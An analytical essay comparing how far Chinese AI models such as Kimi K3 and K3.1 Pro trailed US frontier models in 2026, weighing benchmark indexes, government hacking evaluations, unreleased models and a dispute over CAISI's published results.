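Axios wrote that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought K3 could cut the gap to "weeks". Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, "to the surprise of many in Washington". Both articles appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Chow disclosed this and counted a new Alibaba model as part of the advance. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." His own report on K3 was more confident and was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot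 AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Investors were calmer than they had been about R1. Mowshowitz reports that Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day and Nvidia's a little over 2%. In January 2025, Google's had fallen 4.2% and Nvidia's 17%. Google fell more than Nvidia this time, which suggests that investors now worried more about competition between models than about demand for chips, though one day's prices are weak evidence for that.

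The talk of "weeks" was accurate on Artificial Analysis's index, where scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or five to seven weeks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The ECI figure is preliminary because scaling01 calculated K3's score of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, from early results published by Epoch and Moonshot. On the scores Epoch had published in May, the bottom of that range is about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top with GPT-5.5, from April 2026. K3 might therefore have been three to seven months behind.

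The indexes differ because they weight tasks differently. Artificial Analysis chooses its own weights, and 58% of the total comes from agent tasks and fairly short programming tasks, which K3 did very well on. The ECI gives more credit for solving problems that few models can solve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Someone choosing a model for office work might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis ranking, but that ranking is a poor guide to how far a country is from the frontier.

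K3's largest measured deficit was in hacking. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published joint results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, and the testers judged K3 significantly weaker than the best recent models. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result possible, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

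The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. They also ran only a few tests, because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and did not convert the results into months.

Some specialists were not surprised by K3. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind overall and probably six, and noted that its preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that K3 was "roughly where I would expect on the curve". The researcher Ryan Greenblatt was pleasantly surprised but still estimated that its underlying pre-training was about eight months behind. These judgments came after the release, as Amodei's did with R1, but Epoch had published its index before K3 came out, so the trend line already existed and K3's score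 could have fallen above or below it.

### Whether K3 fell inside earlier ranges

The table compares the ECI lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months with what people had said beforehand.

| Earlier statement | Months | Where K3 fell |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, on Chinese models since 2023 | 4 to 14, average 7 | Inside, near the bottom |
| Epoch, on open-weight models in early 2026 | 4 on average | Up to about a month longer |
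| Conventional wisdom, according to Fedasiuk | 6 to 8 | About a month too short |
| American leaders' view, according to Axios | 6 to 12 | About a month too short |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek's V4 Pro | 8 | About three months too short |

K3 fell within Epoch's range, the only one in the table with a stated method and data. That range described the past, but it would also have been correct as a forecast. The less formal ranges missed by about a month, which is less than the uncertainty in K3's score. Before R1, estimates of two or three years had missed by ten months or more. On this evidence, measuring the models corrected much of the earlier error.

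People were surprised anyway, largely because they changed measures without noticing. The eight-month lag that CAISI reported on 1 May was for DeepSeek on CAISI's own tests. The lag of weeks in headlines eleven weeks later was for Moonshot on Artificial Analysis's index. On the ECI alone, Moonshot's lag fell from about six and a half months with K2.6 in April to about five with K3 in July, which is real progress but far from a collapse of the American lead.

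### Why the figures of late 2026 disagree

Estimates of the gap still varied widely at the end of the year. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence report of 5 October that put the American lead at 3%, the smallest ever, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Eleven days later, Epoch estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* took its overall figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

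These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a mixed set of questions and puzzles, where V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and the best Anthropic model got 83.4. The difference is 2.8% of the higher score. Measured by points lost, the gap is 14%, because DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6. Neither percentage gives a lag in months. Calculating that would require the date when an American model first scored 81.1. The Bloomberg analyst, Robert Lea, also warned that such rankings change. Only three of the 15 highest-scoring models were Chinese.

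Epoch's hacking figure is for a different model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and for a skill in which American models had recently pulled well ahead. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had seen, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It warned that it could not predict from its estimate of 4 to 7 months whether open models would make the same jumps. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 equal in hacking to Opus 4.6, a model from February. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, its figure of six to seven months also leads to roughly February. Z.ai's new model may not have made the April jump yet, so that Z.ai's lag grew as time passed.

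Even for one model on one index, the lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. K3.1 Pro matched the score that Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 52 days later, on 23 October, and published its weights on 4 November, after 64 days. Raschka's figure of 93 days counts to 3 December. When the count ends at the release of the weights, K3 was 95 days behind and R1 was 130 days behind.

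The gap widens whenever an American company releases a better model and shrinks when a Chinese company responds. Before K3.1 Pro, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 12 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to the columnist 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the model's launch score as 55, three points behind Opus 5.5. By 4 December, the gap was again 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, which is why K3.1 Pro could score 55 in October when the weaker K3 had scored 57 in July. Raschka used the company's separate Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time.

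People underestimate the gap when they react to launches and overestimate it when they react to a lack of releases. 佘 writes that after two quiet months, people in China were asking whether the country's models were finished, and whether new American defences against distillation had stopped them. Bloomberg Intelligence published its record-low figure during this period of pessimism. V4.1 Flash did very well on LiveBench, but it was a small, fast model that attracted little attention, and no Chinese company had released a new flagship since July.

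The pattern also threw off one of the few dated forecasts. *Prediction*, an undated post by Dborin on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, gives 3 December 2026 in its title as the day when an open model would reach the frontier. Dborin got the date by extending the trend in Artificial Analysis's scores. In late October, when the gap was three points, the forecast looked nearly right, but on 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. A range of several months would have suited the evidence better than a single day, though readers could at least check Dborin's claim.

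### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures exclude unreleased models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, giving access only to selected organisations. Anthropic's staff had been using some version of it since 24 February. From Anthropic's published results, scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, well above K3's. Mythos Preview lengthens the forward-looking gap but not K3's backward-looking one. No Chinese model had matched it when K3 came out, 100 days after the announcement, so the forward-looking gap was more than three months and still growing.

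scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so close because American companies were holding back their best models, unsure whether the law would let them release systems so capable of cyberattacks. Later events gave this some support. By mid-September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of these must have been well advanced in July, though nobody outside the companies can say which were finished.

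scaling01 extended the trend lines and forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. On Raschka's scores, K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5, which scaling01 rated one point below Mythos Preview. Raschka used a different index, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests the forecast date was about right or slightly late. Few earlier forecasts gave both a date and a range.

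Chinese companies hold models back too. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Alibaba offers some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service, according to Epoch's data. A lag measured on open-weight models can therefore overstate China's lag, either by leaving out a strong closed model or by counting a model only from the date its weights were published. Open-weight models and Chinese models may also overlap less as American companies release open models of their own. Amazon's Ergo, the best of these in December, was about six months behind.

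Closed models are also harder to check. Anyone with a suitable server could run R1 on the day it was released in January 2025. The British and American testers had to examine K3 before its weights were public, and the way it was hosted limited the tests they could run. If Chinese companies keep their best models closed, foreign governments will lose much of the advantage they had but wasted with R1.

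### The dispute over what CAISI publishes

In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to complain that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His letter was mainly about propaganda and censorship. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat the party's talking points, and Khanna cited press reports that its latest evaluations no longer included such findings.

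CAISI was still publishing capability results. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 that summer and updated the joint K3 results the day before Khanna wrote. The missing findings matter to anyone worried about Chinese influence, but they are irrelevant to how many months China is behind. Khanna wrote that China might be only three to six months behind, which includes K3's lag on the ECI.

Khanna also asked Lutnick about a more serious problem for estimates of the gap: reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models. He also noted that CAISI had lost two leaders since April: Collin Burns, ousted after four days, and Chris Fall, who resigned after three months. Khanna relied on press coverage, and his letter does not identify the blocked assessments or their results. If officials had suppressed reports that made Chinese models look strong, the published ones would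 exaggerate the American lead, even if CAISI had run each test carefully. Until the department says what, if anything, it withheld, Epoch's and AISI's figures are a necessary check on CAISI's.
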